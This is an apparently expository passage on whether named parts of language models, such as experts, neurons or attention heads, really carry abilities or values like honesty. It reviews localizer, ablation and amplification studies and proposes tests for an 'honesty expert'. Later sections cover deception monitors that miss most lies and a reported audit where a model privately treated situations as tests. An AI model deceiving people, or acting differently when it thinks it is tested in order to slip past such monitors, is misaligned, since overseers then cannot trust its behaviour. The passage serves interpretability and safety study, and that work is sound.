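Neuroscientists find a brain network with a localizer, a pair of tasks that differ mainly in the ability of interest, and look for where activity differs most between the two. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied three localizers to MiCRo, found the 10% of the model's units whose activity differed most between the paired tasks, and counted how many were in each expert. This check is more independent than the routing tests because the localizers predate the model and don't use GPT-4o's labels.

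An early version of the paper reported that the localizers found the Language and Logic experts but not the Social one. The later version changes this only in part:

- The Logic expert contained most of the units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, in both Llama models.
- Units selective for language were concentrated in the Language expert in early layers, but in the World expert in later ones.
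- The theory of mind localizer was still less effective at finding the Social expert, although it did better in the larger model.

Only the Logic expert passes cleanly, and its localizer used only arithmetic. Many of the expert's training examples were mathematics problems, so the result supports the name "arithmetic expert" at least as well as "Logic expert". EPFL mentions only this test in its public account of the model.

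AlKhamissi and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak Social result. A model may need to be good at social reasoning before anyone can locate the ability, which would explain why the result improves with size. The localizer is also small, with 10 pairs of stories, compared with 100 pairs of items for arithmetic and 240 for language. In each pair, one story is about a person with an outdated belief and the other is about an outdated photograph. With so few pairs, units can seem selective because of accidental differences between the stories.

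A rival explanation is that localizers of this kind don't find the units that matter, whatever the size of the units. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the theory of mind and arithmetic localizers to 16 ordinary models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They switched off the 1% of units that each localizer ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from switching off random units or the lowest-ranked ones.

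Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the lowest-ranked units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top ones. Removing units from the arithmetic localizer also hurt performance on all three theory of mind benchmarks more than removing units from the theory of mind localizer did.

The small set of stories can't fully explain this failure, because the arithmetic localizer failed too. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic localizer may be too narrow, since it contrasts only easy and hard addition and subtraction. Their result is a reason to give less weight to both the failure to find MiCRo's Social expert and the success in finding its Logic expert when judging whether those experts match their names. For the Logic expert, the ablations are stronger evidence than the localizer.

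#### Finding social reasoning without named experts

A different method does find neurons that matter for social reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters whose parts had no assigned roles. It used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a second version with a small change that reversed the answer. In one version of a social problem, a colleague takes credit for someone's work and that person feels angry. In the other, the colleague helps with a flat tire and the person feels grateful.

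They estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by the effect of a small change in activation on the model's preference for the right answer:

$$\text{importance} \approx (a_{\text{alternative}} - a_{\text{original}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers. If the activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the derivative is 0.4, the estimated change in $L$ is $-1.5 \times 0.4 = -0.6$. The arithmetic and theory of mind localizers measure only how activity differs, so they can select a neuron that has no effect on the answer.

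Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative version, and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Neurons from | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Average drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
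| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average side effects are all less than a third of the intended effect. However, when Salomone and colleagues applied the one-third rule to Command A+, they used the worst side effect, which can exceed a third even when the average does not. Some tasks within a domain are also very similar, such as the same arithmetic in different formats, which would make the intended effects larger.

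Social reasoning had the smallest effect on its own domain. Perhaps the models have more backups for it, or the social tasks have less in common with one another. Either would make a Social expert harder to find than a Logic expert. The method also found no separation among the three kinds of reasoning in GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks. This fits the idea that a model must have an ability before anyone can locate it. MiCRo's base models are much smaller than the six in this study.

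These results make MiCRo's aim more plausible, because training on text alone seems to produce a similar division. They also raise a problem for its names, because the six models used largely different neurons for physical and formal reasoning, while MiCRo trained its Logic expert on both physics and mathematics problems. A designer who picks the categories in advance may group abilities that a model would otherwise process with different neurons.

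### Roles in multimodal models

Some designers assign experts roles unrelated to subject matter. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as a film's poster and plot summary. With two inputs, the model has four experts. Two "uniqueness" experts should each rely on one input, a "redundancy" expert should capture what both inputs convey, and a "synergy" expert should capture what only the combination reveals.

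Training encourages these roles by replacing one input with random noise. When noise replaces the poster, the poster expert's output should change and the plot expert's should not. When noise replaces either input, the redundancy expert's output should remain stable and the synergy expert's should change.

Kim and colleagues tested the roles on artificial data built so that the correct expert was known. The table gives the average routing weight that the correct expert received. An even split among four experts would give each 25%.

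| What determines the answer | Roles only | Roles plus a penalty for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First input alone | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Second input alone | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| The combination of both | 16.1% | 27.0% |
| Either input | 26.2% | 39.6% |

With roles only, the correct expert received less than an even share of the weight in two of the four cases. The synergy expert received 16% on problems made for synergy. The training had specified how each expert should respond to missing inputs, but this did little to make the router use the right one.

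The researchers suspected that the experts' internal representations were too similar. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two experts arrange the same set of examples and is 1 when the arrangements match up to rotation and scale. On ENRICO, a dataset of app screens, the average CKA between experts with roles was 0.48. Adding a penalty on similarity reduced it to 0.05. On medical records, the penalty reduced it only from 0.43 to 0.30. Experts with roles still overlapped considerably before the penalty was added, but the paper does not report the similarity for experts without roles, so we can't tell whether the roles had reduced it at all.

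The penalty raised the correct expert's weight by 11 to 13 points in every case, but experts with the wrong roles together still received 58% to 73% of the weight. The names became more accurate but still described the model's division of work poorly.

#### Whether roles made explanations more faithful

Kim and colleagues also asked whether roles improve explanations of the model's predictions, where an explanation ranks input features by importance. If the ranking is faithful, hiding the top features should change the prediction more than hiding random ones (comprehensiveness), and keeping only the top features should preserve the prediction better than keeping only random ones (sufficiency). On ENRICO, for the model with roles only, hiding the top features lowered the predicted class's score by 19.0 on average, while hiding random ones lowered it by 5.8, a gap of 13.2.

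| Model | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| No roles, no penalty | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Penalty only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Averaged over three runs, both measures were worse with roles alone, and roles combined with the penalty gave the best result. The combined model's comprehensiveness gap had a standard deviation of 11.4 across runs. The drop from 16.5 to 13.2 with roles alone is about the size of that model's variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that roles alone did not help than that they did harm.

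The way the researchers chose the penalty's strength also favored the penalized models. They tried 18 strengths and kept the one with the largest comprehensiveness gap on validation data, as long as accuracy held up. The models without a penalty had no setting to tune. Final scores came from separate test data, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

Even a perfectly faithful ranking would not show that an expert's name fits it. The rankings combine feature relevance across all the experts, so they can correctly identify the parts of a screen that mattered even if "synergy" is a bad name for the expert that used them. The penalty also improved explanations in a sparse model without assigned roles, where the comprehensiveness gap rose from 20.2 to 29.0. Separating experts therefore seems useful whether or not they are named.

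### Experts trained on separate datasets

A stronger way to control what an expert learns is to train it apart from the others. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, trained copies of one pretrained language model separately on areas such as mathematics and code. They then used the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts in a single model, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the combined model further so that it could learn to route tokens.

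*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea for organizations that don't want to share their data. Each organization trains an expert on its own texts alongside a frozen copy of a public model, which keeps the separately trained experts compatible. The organizations can then combine their experts, and a user can leave out any expert later.

In *Branch-Train-MiX* and *FlexOlmo*, a name such as "the code expert" at first accurately describes what the expert was trained on. *Branch-Train-MiX* then trains the combined model on mixed data, which makes the name a less complete description. The names stay more accurate in *FlexOlmo* because its experts do not need to train together after they are combined. If only one expert was trained on a publisher's articles, leaving that expert out removes whatever the model learned from them.

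An expert's training data does not determine what it does. Every expert in these systems starts from a general model, so the code expert can probably still process ordinary prose, and the others can process some code. Removing the code expert might do little harm to programming if the public model was already good at it. An expert's dataset can also differ from the others in ways its name doesn't mention. Suppose an expert called "the law expert" is trained on German court rulings. If the other experts have seen little German, the router may use it for German recipes and rarely for English contracts. The name would describe the expert's training data but mislead people about what the expert does.

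An experimenter could check whether an expert specializes in law or in German by testing the combined model with and without it on four kinds of text: German law, English law, German recipes and English recipes. Removing a law expert should affect performance on both kinds of legal text, while removing a German expert should affect both kinds of German text.

### Confining what each part can learn

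Gradient routing offers similar control within a single network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply masks to the gradients, the signals that tell each parameter how to change during training. In its simplest form, the update to parameter $\theta_j$ is

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \sum_x m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and the designer sets the mask $m_j(x)$. Suppose a designer wants to confine knowledge of virology to one region of a network. For texts labeled as virology, the mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, so only the region learns from them. For other texts the mask can be 1 everywhere.

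Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from a text. The whole network can still help process virology texts, even if only a designated region learns from them. After training, the designer can delete that region and measure what the model has lost, so ablation is part of the method.

The mask guarantees only that labeled texts did not directly change the parameters outside the region. Those parameters can still learn about viruses from unlabeled texts. Cloud and colleagues report an effect they call absorption, which reduces this problem. Once a region becomes useful for the labeled texts, it also tends to take over learning from related unlabeled ones, probably because it already predicts them well and leaves less error for the other parameters to correct.

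Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but the region can also acquire more than its name suggests. A region for virology might absorb much of what the model learns about cells and immunity, because the same computations help with both. Deleting the region would then remove some ordinary medical knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge. To justify the name, the designer would have to show that the deletion makes the model worse at virology, including on texts the labelers missed, and leaves its knowledge of neighboring parts of biology largely intact.

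## What evidence would show that a component carries a value

Knowledge is fairly easy to test, because questions about virology have right answers and an experimenter can see which ones a damaged model gets wrong. Values are harder, because a model with no inclination to be honest can still know what honesty requires and write sentences that sound frank. Suppose an analyst calls a subnetwork "the honesty expert". The name could refer to any of four things:

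- Words about honesty. The expert is active on "honest", "truth" and "lie", even in "honestly, the soup was fine".
- Situations where honesty is at stake. The expert is active when a seller knows of a fault that the buyer hasn't noticed, whatever words the text uses.
- Honest-sounding behavior. The expert's output makes the model write "to be frank" or "I could be wrong", which it can do just as well in a false statement.
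- A disposition to be honest when it costs something. Because of the expert, the model tells the truth even where a lie would please the user or earn a higher score.

Only the disposition is a value. A model that lied whenever lying helped it could have experts of the other three kinds. It would even need something that tracks when honesty is at stake, because deceiving people skillfully requires noticing what they don't know.

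### Representing honesty and valuing it

Philosophers have worked out standards for a neighboring question, which is when activity inside a model represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for properties of language, such as whether a noun is singular or plural:

- Information: the pattern of activations bears information about the property.
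- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong.

For honesty, the information criterion requires that an analyst can predict from the expert's activity whether honesty is at stake. The use criterion requires that this information affects what the model does. The misrepresentation criterion helps establish what the activity is about. Suppose the expert is active when an actor on stage recites a line containing the word "liar". If the expert represents situations where honesty is at stake, its activity is a mistake, since nobody in the theater is being deceived, but there is no mistake if it represents words about lying.

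*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. The 2025 paper also objects that the criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes the resulting claims less general. This objection matters for values because a disposition that appears in only one task is not a value. An expert might meet Harding's criteria when the model answers ethics questions but have no effect when it writes a sales pitch.

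A component can meet all three criteria for representation without carrying a value. A skilled deceiver represents that honesty is at stake, sometimes mistakenly, and uses that information to choose better lies. A value concerns how the model tends to act on what it represents about a situation.

A component carries a value if it selectively causes the model to favor what the value favors, across varied wording and situations. It must do so even when this conflicts with something else the model tends to pursue, and even after further training that isn't aimed at the value. This definition adds three requirements to Harding's: the effect must be in the direction of the value, persist when there is such a conflict, and last through further training.

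### Seven tests

Each of the following tests removes an explanation that would otherwise compete with the claim that an expert carries honesty as a value.

| Test | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Controlled wording: vary the words and the stakes separately | The expert responds to words about honesty |
| Held-out situations: use topics and sources that played no part in finding the expert | The expert fits accidental features of the original examples |
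| Ablation against a random-expert baseline | The model doesn't need the expert, or any damage of that size would have the same effect |
| Selectivity: measure other values and abilities too | The expert supplies something more general that honest answers require |
| Amplification: strengthen the expert's output | Honest answers need the expert, but it doesn't push the model toward them |
| Conflicts between values: make honesty compete with another aim | The honest answer was also the easiest or most pleasing one |
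| Stability after further training | The effect is a passing product of one stage of training |

The order of the tests matters because if a component fails an early one, its results on later ones are hard to interpret. For example, amplifying a component that only detects the word "honesty" could make a model talk about honesty more, and a careless judge might score that as greater honesty.

Ablation also needs a control specific to honesty. A model can only lie about what it knows, so after the ablation an experimenter has to ask about the same facts in a neutral setting. If the model now gets them wrong there too, the ablation has removed knowledge and may not have affected honesty.

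### Words and stakes

Here is an invented example of the wording test. An experimenter writes four sets of passages and records an expert's mean activity on each:

| | Honesty at stake | Honesty not at stake |
|---|---|---|
| With honesty words | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Without honesty words | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The top left set might include "Should she be honest with the buyer about the cracked engine?", and the top right set might include "Honestly, the soup was fine". The bottom left set might include "The buyer asks whether the engine has ever failed, and it failed last week", and the bottom right set might include "The buyer parks beside the fence".

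The word effect is the average difference that honesty words make when the stakes are the same:

$$\frac{(0.42 - 0.09) + (0.40 - 0.08)}{2} = 0.325.$$

The stake effect is the average difference that the stakes make when the wording is the same:

$$\frac{(0.42 - 0.40) + (0.09 - 0.08)}{2} = 0.015.$$

The words matter more than 20 times as much as the stakes, so this expert is a word detector. An analyst who compared only the top left set with the bottom right one would have found 0.42 against 0.08, and could easily have announced an honesty expert. (If the 0.40 and the 0.09 traded places, the stake effect would be 0.325. The expert would then track situations where honesty is at stake, which is still not a value.)

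Something very similar has happened with real components. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched sparse autoencoders for features that distinguish moral from neutral prompts. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", as in "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". In a small Llama model, the search found 91 features in one layer. The researchers then exchanged the endings and measured the features' mean activation again:

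| | Ending in "morally" | Neutral ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prompts | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.096 | 0.001 |

By the same calculation, the word effect is 0.119 and the content effect is 0.030, so the word mattered about four times as much as the content. The content made hardly any difference unless the word was present.

The result held in a larger test with new phrases and 14 autoencoders. When every phrase ended in "is morally", descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain" activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral ones. Without the word "morally", activation on the moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level. These autoencoders captured little of how the model's internal activity differs between acceptable and unacceptable acts, so the test does not rule out moral features that they missed.

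The way an analyst elicits a value also affects which kind of component turns up. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers without any instruction about values to its answers when told to prioritize a particular value. Neurons specific to the instructed answers mostly responded to keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. Neurons specific to the uninstructed answers responded to broader cues, which for achievement included personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even in text that never named the value. A language model wrote these descriptions from each neuron's inputs, so they share the weaknesses of automatic labels for experts. Still, they suggest that a search based on prompts like "you value security" will tend to find components that respond to particular words.

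### Moral judgment without moral parts

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) counts a neuron as ethics-related when its automatic description matches a rule. The paper states that only interventions could show whether the neuron is responsible for a moral answer.

Liga and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention step. They gave the model a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", replaced one head's output with its output for "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", and measured how far the model shifted from negative words toward positive ones. In each of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they chose the ten heads that responded most distinctively to moral phrases.

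They then tested these heads on new pairs of phrases, which five annotators had sorted without knowing the intended categories. Some pairs concerned morality and others prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. For example, "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party" was paired with "Avoiding the host when you arrive at a party".

The heads did well on the first three tests. Ablating them removed 23% of the model's preference for the better act in moral pairs (the median across models), and 18% when the prompt did not contain "morally". On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments, ablation removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while ablating ten random heads removed 1% to 3%.

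The heads failed the selectivity test. On the pairs about other norms, ablating them removed 28% of the preference with the word "morally" and 21% without it, slightly more than on the moral pairs. They also carried the same share of the effect for both kinds of pair (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", they were just as involved in comparing winning a raffle with losing one, which doesn't require judging anyone's conduct. Liga and colleagues therefore call them an evaluation circuit. If the comparison had included only moral and neutral phrases, "moral heads" would have seemed a reasonable name.

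Some smaller parts are more specific to morality. In eight models, removing a direction associated with moral words from the hidden state weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11%, and in seven of the eight it weakened other judgments by less. In four Llama models, ablating the 25 neurons per layer that best separated moral pairs from other pairs weakened moral judgments by 5% to 9% and left other judgments almost unchanged.

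A stricter comparison weakens the case for those neurons. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios, called "twins", that differ only in who bears the harm, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The first is mainly a moral matter and the second mainly a matter of prudence. Ablating the neurons weakened both judgments about equally, so they seem to respond to the kind of situation and not to the moral standard. A comparable pair for honesty would use the same false statement word for word and vary only whether the speaker knows it is false.

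#### Reasoning about people

The study of 46 tasks by Han and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that a model's parts can be selective for social matters. It matters here because a reader might take neurons for social reasoning to be neurons for caring about people. As the last section described, disrupting the neurons for one social task harmed other social tasks more than tasks in other domains. Han and colleagues also checked that similarity in the prompts' meaning did not explain why tasks shared neurons.

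Three of the nine social tasks are about what someone feels, two about beliefs and goals, two about relationships and interactions, and two about norms, including moral judgments. All nine measure an ability that a model needs both to comfort a grieving person and to manipulate one, so a component's selectivity for social reasoning is weak evidence that it carries a value. Even the norm tasks only test whether a model can identify the correct judgment, and a model that answers them perfectly can still ignore the norm when it acts.

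Another difficulty is that the same stories can justify different names for a component. In neuroscience, stories about moral intent have activated the brain region associated with theory of mind. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, included such stories in a new set of tests for language models. The set has 100 stories in each condition, far more than the ten pairs that failed to locate the Social expert in MiCRo. Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence that a model has parts for theory of mind, and suggestive evidence that the same parts help it work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

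If a model uses one component to reason about beliefs in any conversation where they matter, an analyst who contrasts stories about deception with stories about the weather could find that component instead of one specific to honesty. To tell the two apart, the analyst would need control stories that require as much reasoning about beliefs as the deception stories do. Stories about surprise parties would work, because a surprise party depends on a false belief that few people would object to.

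### Turning a value up

Most studies that name neurons for values rely on amplification. They usually take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory groups ten basic values, including benevolence, security, achievement and power, into four broader dimensions.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, had models answer questions while playing a character with a given value, and again while playing one with the opposite value. They selected neurons whose activation rates differed by at least 3 percentage points between the two roles. If a neuron is active for 40% of the prompts with a tradition-minded character and 35% of those with the opposite character, the difference is 0.05. At the strength they used, the method multiplies its activation by 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.10. The method also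 suppresses the neurons associated with the opposite value.

When the models later answered without playing a character, these edits shifted the values their answers expressed. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores for the four dimensions reached 4.08 to 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.65 to 4.42 for neurons chosen by three other methods. Editing random neurons made no substantial difference. The researchers also kept each value's name and keywords out of the character descriptions, which makes it less likely that the neurons only detect those words.

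The neurons could still be part of the model's ability to portray characters. The instructions told the model to "forget who you are and fully immerse yourself" in the value, and an actor can play an honest character without being honest. As with the religion experts that Athmaram and colleagues studied, successfully amplifying a component also does not show that the model normally relies on it.

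#### One value or several?

Raising one value often raises others as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, call this value leakage. Let $\Delta_{i \to j}$ be the change in the model's success rate on value $j$ when the experimenter amplifies value $i$. The leakage is

$$\frac{\max(\Delta_{i \to j},\, 0)}{\Delta_{j \to j}},$$

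where $\Delta_{j \to j}$ is the change from amplifying value $j$ itself. Suppose amplifying achievement raises the rate for power from 10% to 30%, and amplifying power directly raises it from 10% to 60%. The leakage is 20/50, or 0.4.

Yang and colleagues compared two methods on Llama-3-8B. Average leakage was 0.673 for an earlier method, which adds a single direction to the whole hidden state, and 0.402 for their own, which edits a few percent of the neurons. Most of the remaining leakage went to related values. Their method also raised the share of answers in which the model chose in line with achievement from 6% to 52%, while editing random neurons left the rates close to those of the unedited model.

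An average leakage of 0.40 is better than 0.67, but it means that an untargeted value still rose two-fifths as much as it would have if targeted. This exceeds the one-third limit that Salomone and colleagues set for the worst side effect, although the two measures use different denominators. The formula also counts only increases, so leakage would be zero if amplifying achievement made a model less benevolent, even though that decrease would matter to anyone who wanted to change only one value.

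Yang and colleagues point out that some leakage is unavoidable because human values are related. Someone who becomes more benevolent will probably also become more concerned with the welfare of strangers. A reasonable standard for selectivity would therefore allow changes in closely related values but none in knowledge, fluency or unrelated values.

Amplification can also make a model more obedient. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compared the directions found with and without instructions for each of the ten values. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Moving the hidden state along their common direction made models follow instructions better even in translation, where no value was involved. Amplifying an expert that was identified by instructing the model to be honest might therefore increase compliance with any instruction,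 including one to deceive.

#### Names that come from the training target

Designers have also built models with components named for values. H3Fusion (2024) combines models tuned separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, using each as an expert. ArmoRM (2024) is a reward model, which scores other models' answers, usually to guide their training. It gives separate scores for qualities such as honesty, and a gating network sets the weight of each score.

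These names describe training targets. A part of a reward model that learns from ratings of honesty will predict what raters consider honest. If the raters couldn't check the facts, it may only predict what sounds honest. Even an accurate honesty score is a judgment about another model's answer, so it could at most help pass a value on to a model trained with it. The experts in a combined model affect that model's answers and could carry a value, but tuning them separately doesn't show that they do. They would have to pass the same seven tests.

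### When honesty costs something

In most conversations the honest answer is also the helpful one, so ordinary questions can't distinguish a model that values honesty from one that wants to please. The conflict test makes the two diverge. Here is another invented example, in which a model reports on its own work and an honest report sometimes lowers its score:

| | Honest reports when honesty is free | Honest reports when honesty is costly |
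|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 96% | 72% |
| Random experts ablated | 95% | 70% |
| "Honesty expert" ablated | 95% | 41% |

Suppose ablating the expert named for honesty has no apparent effect when honesty has no downside, but lowers the rate of honest answers by 31 points when it does, compared with 2 points for random experts. This would be strong evidence that the expert carries honesty, but not proof. If the same ablation also made the model break promises and abandon correct answers under pressure, the expert might support resistance to pressure in general, in which case "firmness" would be a better name.

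The closest real test is in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, which uses dilemmas written to set two values against each other. Adding the direction for one value made the model's answers favor that value more, as judged by another language model. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, the direction for power increased power-seeking and violations of ethical rules, while the direction for benevolence reduced both. The directions therefore changed the model's choices as well as its vocabulary.

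The experiments added a direction to the whole hidden state, so they don't identify any one component as the cause. They also show that the model can be pushed toward a value in a conflict, but not that it depends on a given component when it upholds the value without being pushed.

Choosing and judging may also rely on different components. In another test, Liga and colleagues showed models the two acts in a pair as options A and B and recorded which one each model chose. In 6 of the 14 models, ablating the evaluation heads weakened the preference in moral pairs more than ablating any of the random sets did, compared with 10 models when they had to judge an act in words. A component that is important for calling a lie wrong may therefore have little effect on whether the model lies.

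### After further training

Developers keep training a model after someone has named its parts, so each name must still fit its part after that training. The only direct evidence here comes from Liga and colleagues, who compared seven models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests.

The overall pattern was stable across all the heads in a model, with a correlation between their shares of the moral effect before and after tuning of 0.88 to 0.96 in six models and 0.78 in the seventh. The top ten heads changed more, so a name given to a single head before tuning would often have been out of date afterward. Separate searches before and after tuning had only two to five of the top ten heads in common in the five smaller models, and six and eight in the two largest. (In a model with 512 heads, two random lists of ten would share 0.2 heads on average.)

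Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion about moral concepts such as care and fairness. Models acquire the general arrangement of these concepts in pretraining, and later training changes parts of it. They studied 14 models, including a sparse one. Zhou and colleagues found that an expert in a sparse model can keep receiving much the same tokens while its neurons change, so stable routing would not show that a value had survived.

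A proper test would be to choose the expert in advance, train the model further on ordinary tasks, and repeat all the other tests on the same expert. Including some training that rewards small dishonesties would be even more informative, because a value that disappears as soon as the model is rewarded for acting against it was not very stable.

### How the studies score

The table applies the seven tests to the five studies that intervened on components or directions. A dash means a study's main results include no such test.

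| Test | Liga and colleagues: moral judgment | Su and colleagues: value neurons | Yang and colleagues: value neurons | *Dual Mechanisms*: value directions | Han and colleagues: social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled wording | Heads pass, features fail | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Held-out situations | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Random baseline | Pass in most models | Pass, for editing | Pass, for editing | – | Compared with other domains |
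| Selectivity | Fail | – | Leakage of 0.40 | Partly | Pass on average |
| Amplification | Affects all judgments | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Conflicts between values | – | Partly | Left open | Pass | – |
| Further training | Partly | – | – | – | – |

The studies showing that a model depends on a component are about judgment or reasoning, while those that change the values a model expresses mostly rely on amplification. Nobody has yet put one component through the whole series of tests. None of the five studies reports results for honesty alone. All five used dense models, so they provide no direct evidence that any expert in a sparse model carries a value. Salomone and colleagues did ablate experts in a sparse model, but they tested languages and skills rather than values.

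### Can a part have a value at all?

A sceptic could say that looking for a value in one component is a mistake because values belong to whole systems. Honesty requires representing the facts, predicting what the listener will believe, and choosing words accordingly. No single expert does all of this, just as no single neuron in an honest person is honest. The choice of words may also depend on things outside the network's weights, such as the instructions the model has received. In a sparse model, an expert that makes honest answers more likely has no effect on a token unless the router selects it, so the disposition belongs at least to the expert and the router together.

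Some findings support the sceptic. Yu and colleagues describe moral concepts in language models as "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled", and the heads that Liga and colleagues identified are involved in evaluation of every kind. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) conclude that refusal is spread unevenly over a model's components. Refusal is, in any case, a behavior rather than a value.

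A part can be a selective cause of something that only the whole can do. Keeping a house at 20°C takes a boiler, pipes, radiators and a thermostat. Turning the thermostat's dial changes only the temperature that the system maintains, whereas removing the boiler changes the temperature and also cuts off the hot water. The dial is a selective cause of the target temperature, while the boiler is necessary for reaching it but not selective. Similarly, an expert could determine how much weight a model gives to honesty while relying on the rest of the network for facts, language and an understanding of the listener.

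On this reading, calling a part "the honesty expert" means only that changing it changes how honest the model is, and changes little else. Experiments have to establish whether any model has such a part, and the answer could differ between models and values. If ablation found hundreds of parts that each made a model slightly more honest, the sceptic would be right about that model. The evidence so far on moral judgment in the models that Liga and colleagues studied is closer to that case, because the parts with large effects contribute to judgments of every kind and the parts specific to morality account for only a few percent.

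## How a wrong label can give false assurance

In the 1970s, programmers sometimes named parts of an AI program after abilities they hoped those parts had. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He advised calling it "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

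The same advice applies to a named expert. "The deception expert was inactive throughout the test" sounds like good news about the model, but the same evidence reported as "Expert 41 in layer 12 was inactive throughout the test" would reassure nobody. McDermott's programmers could at least reread their loop's code. Nobody can tell what an expert does by reading its weights, so people who didn't do the analysis often have only the name to rely on.

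### From a description to a decision

Here is an invented example of how a label's uncertainty can disappear. A language model looks at the 20 passages where some part of a network is most active and describes them as "text about someone deceiving another person". A second model tests the label on 20 more passages. It accepts all ten of the part's own passages and one of ten from other parts, which gives an F1 score of 0.95. Other people then use the label:

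- An engineer puts "Deception (0.95)" on a dashboard. This drops the words "text about", along with any sign that the score comes from 20 passages.
- An auditor sets up an alert for answers that activate the part, and describes it as "a deception monitor (95%)". Readers assume that it catches 95% of deceptive answers.
- An executive deciding whether to deploy the model reads a one-line summary: "Internal monitoring found little deception". The score has disappeared, and the statement is now about the whole model.

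Each person only shortened what the last one wrote. The most serious mistake is in the audit. The score measures whether passages that strongly activate the part are about deception, but a monitor is useful only if deceptive answers activate the part. Liars rarely say that they are lying, so a part that responds to phrases like "he lied to her" could have a perfect score and stay inactive during almost every lie the model tells.

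Herbst and colleagues warn against overtrusting labels because a short description can hide that an expert's behavior depends on the prompt, quirks of the dataset or other experts. They recommend ablation and tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, and advise against using interpretability alone as a safety guarantee.

Auditors already use machine-written descriptions of a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true explanations. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers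 then checked these findings with independent methods, which the invented auditor did not do.

A decision that relies on a wrong label can go wrong in three ways. The named part may be inactive while the model shows the trait the part is named for. Removing the part may leave the trait in place. And a developer may preserve the part through later changes to the model and wrongly conclude that the trait has survived too.

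### A monitor that stays silent

Suppose the model in this example gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are deceptive. The monitor flags 30% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not deceptive | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 158 | 9,842 | 10,000 |

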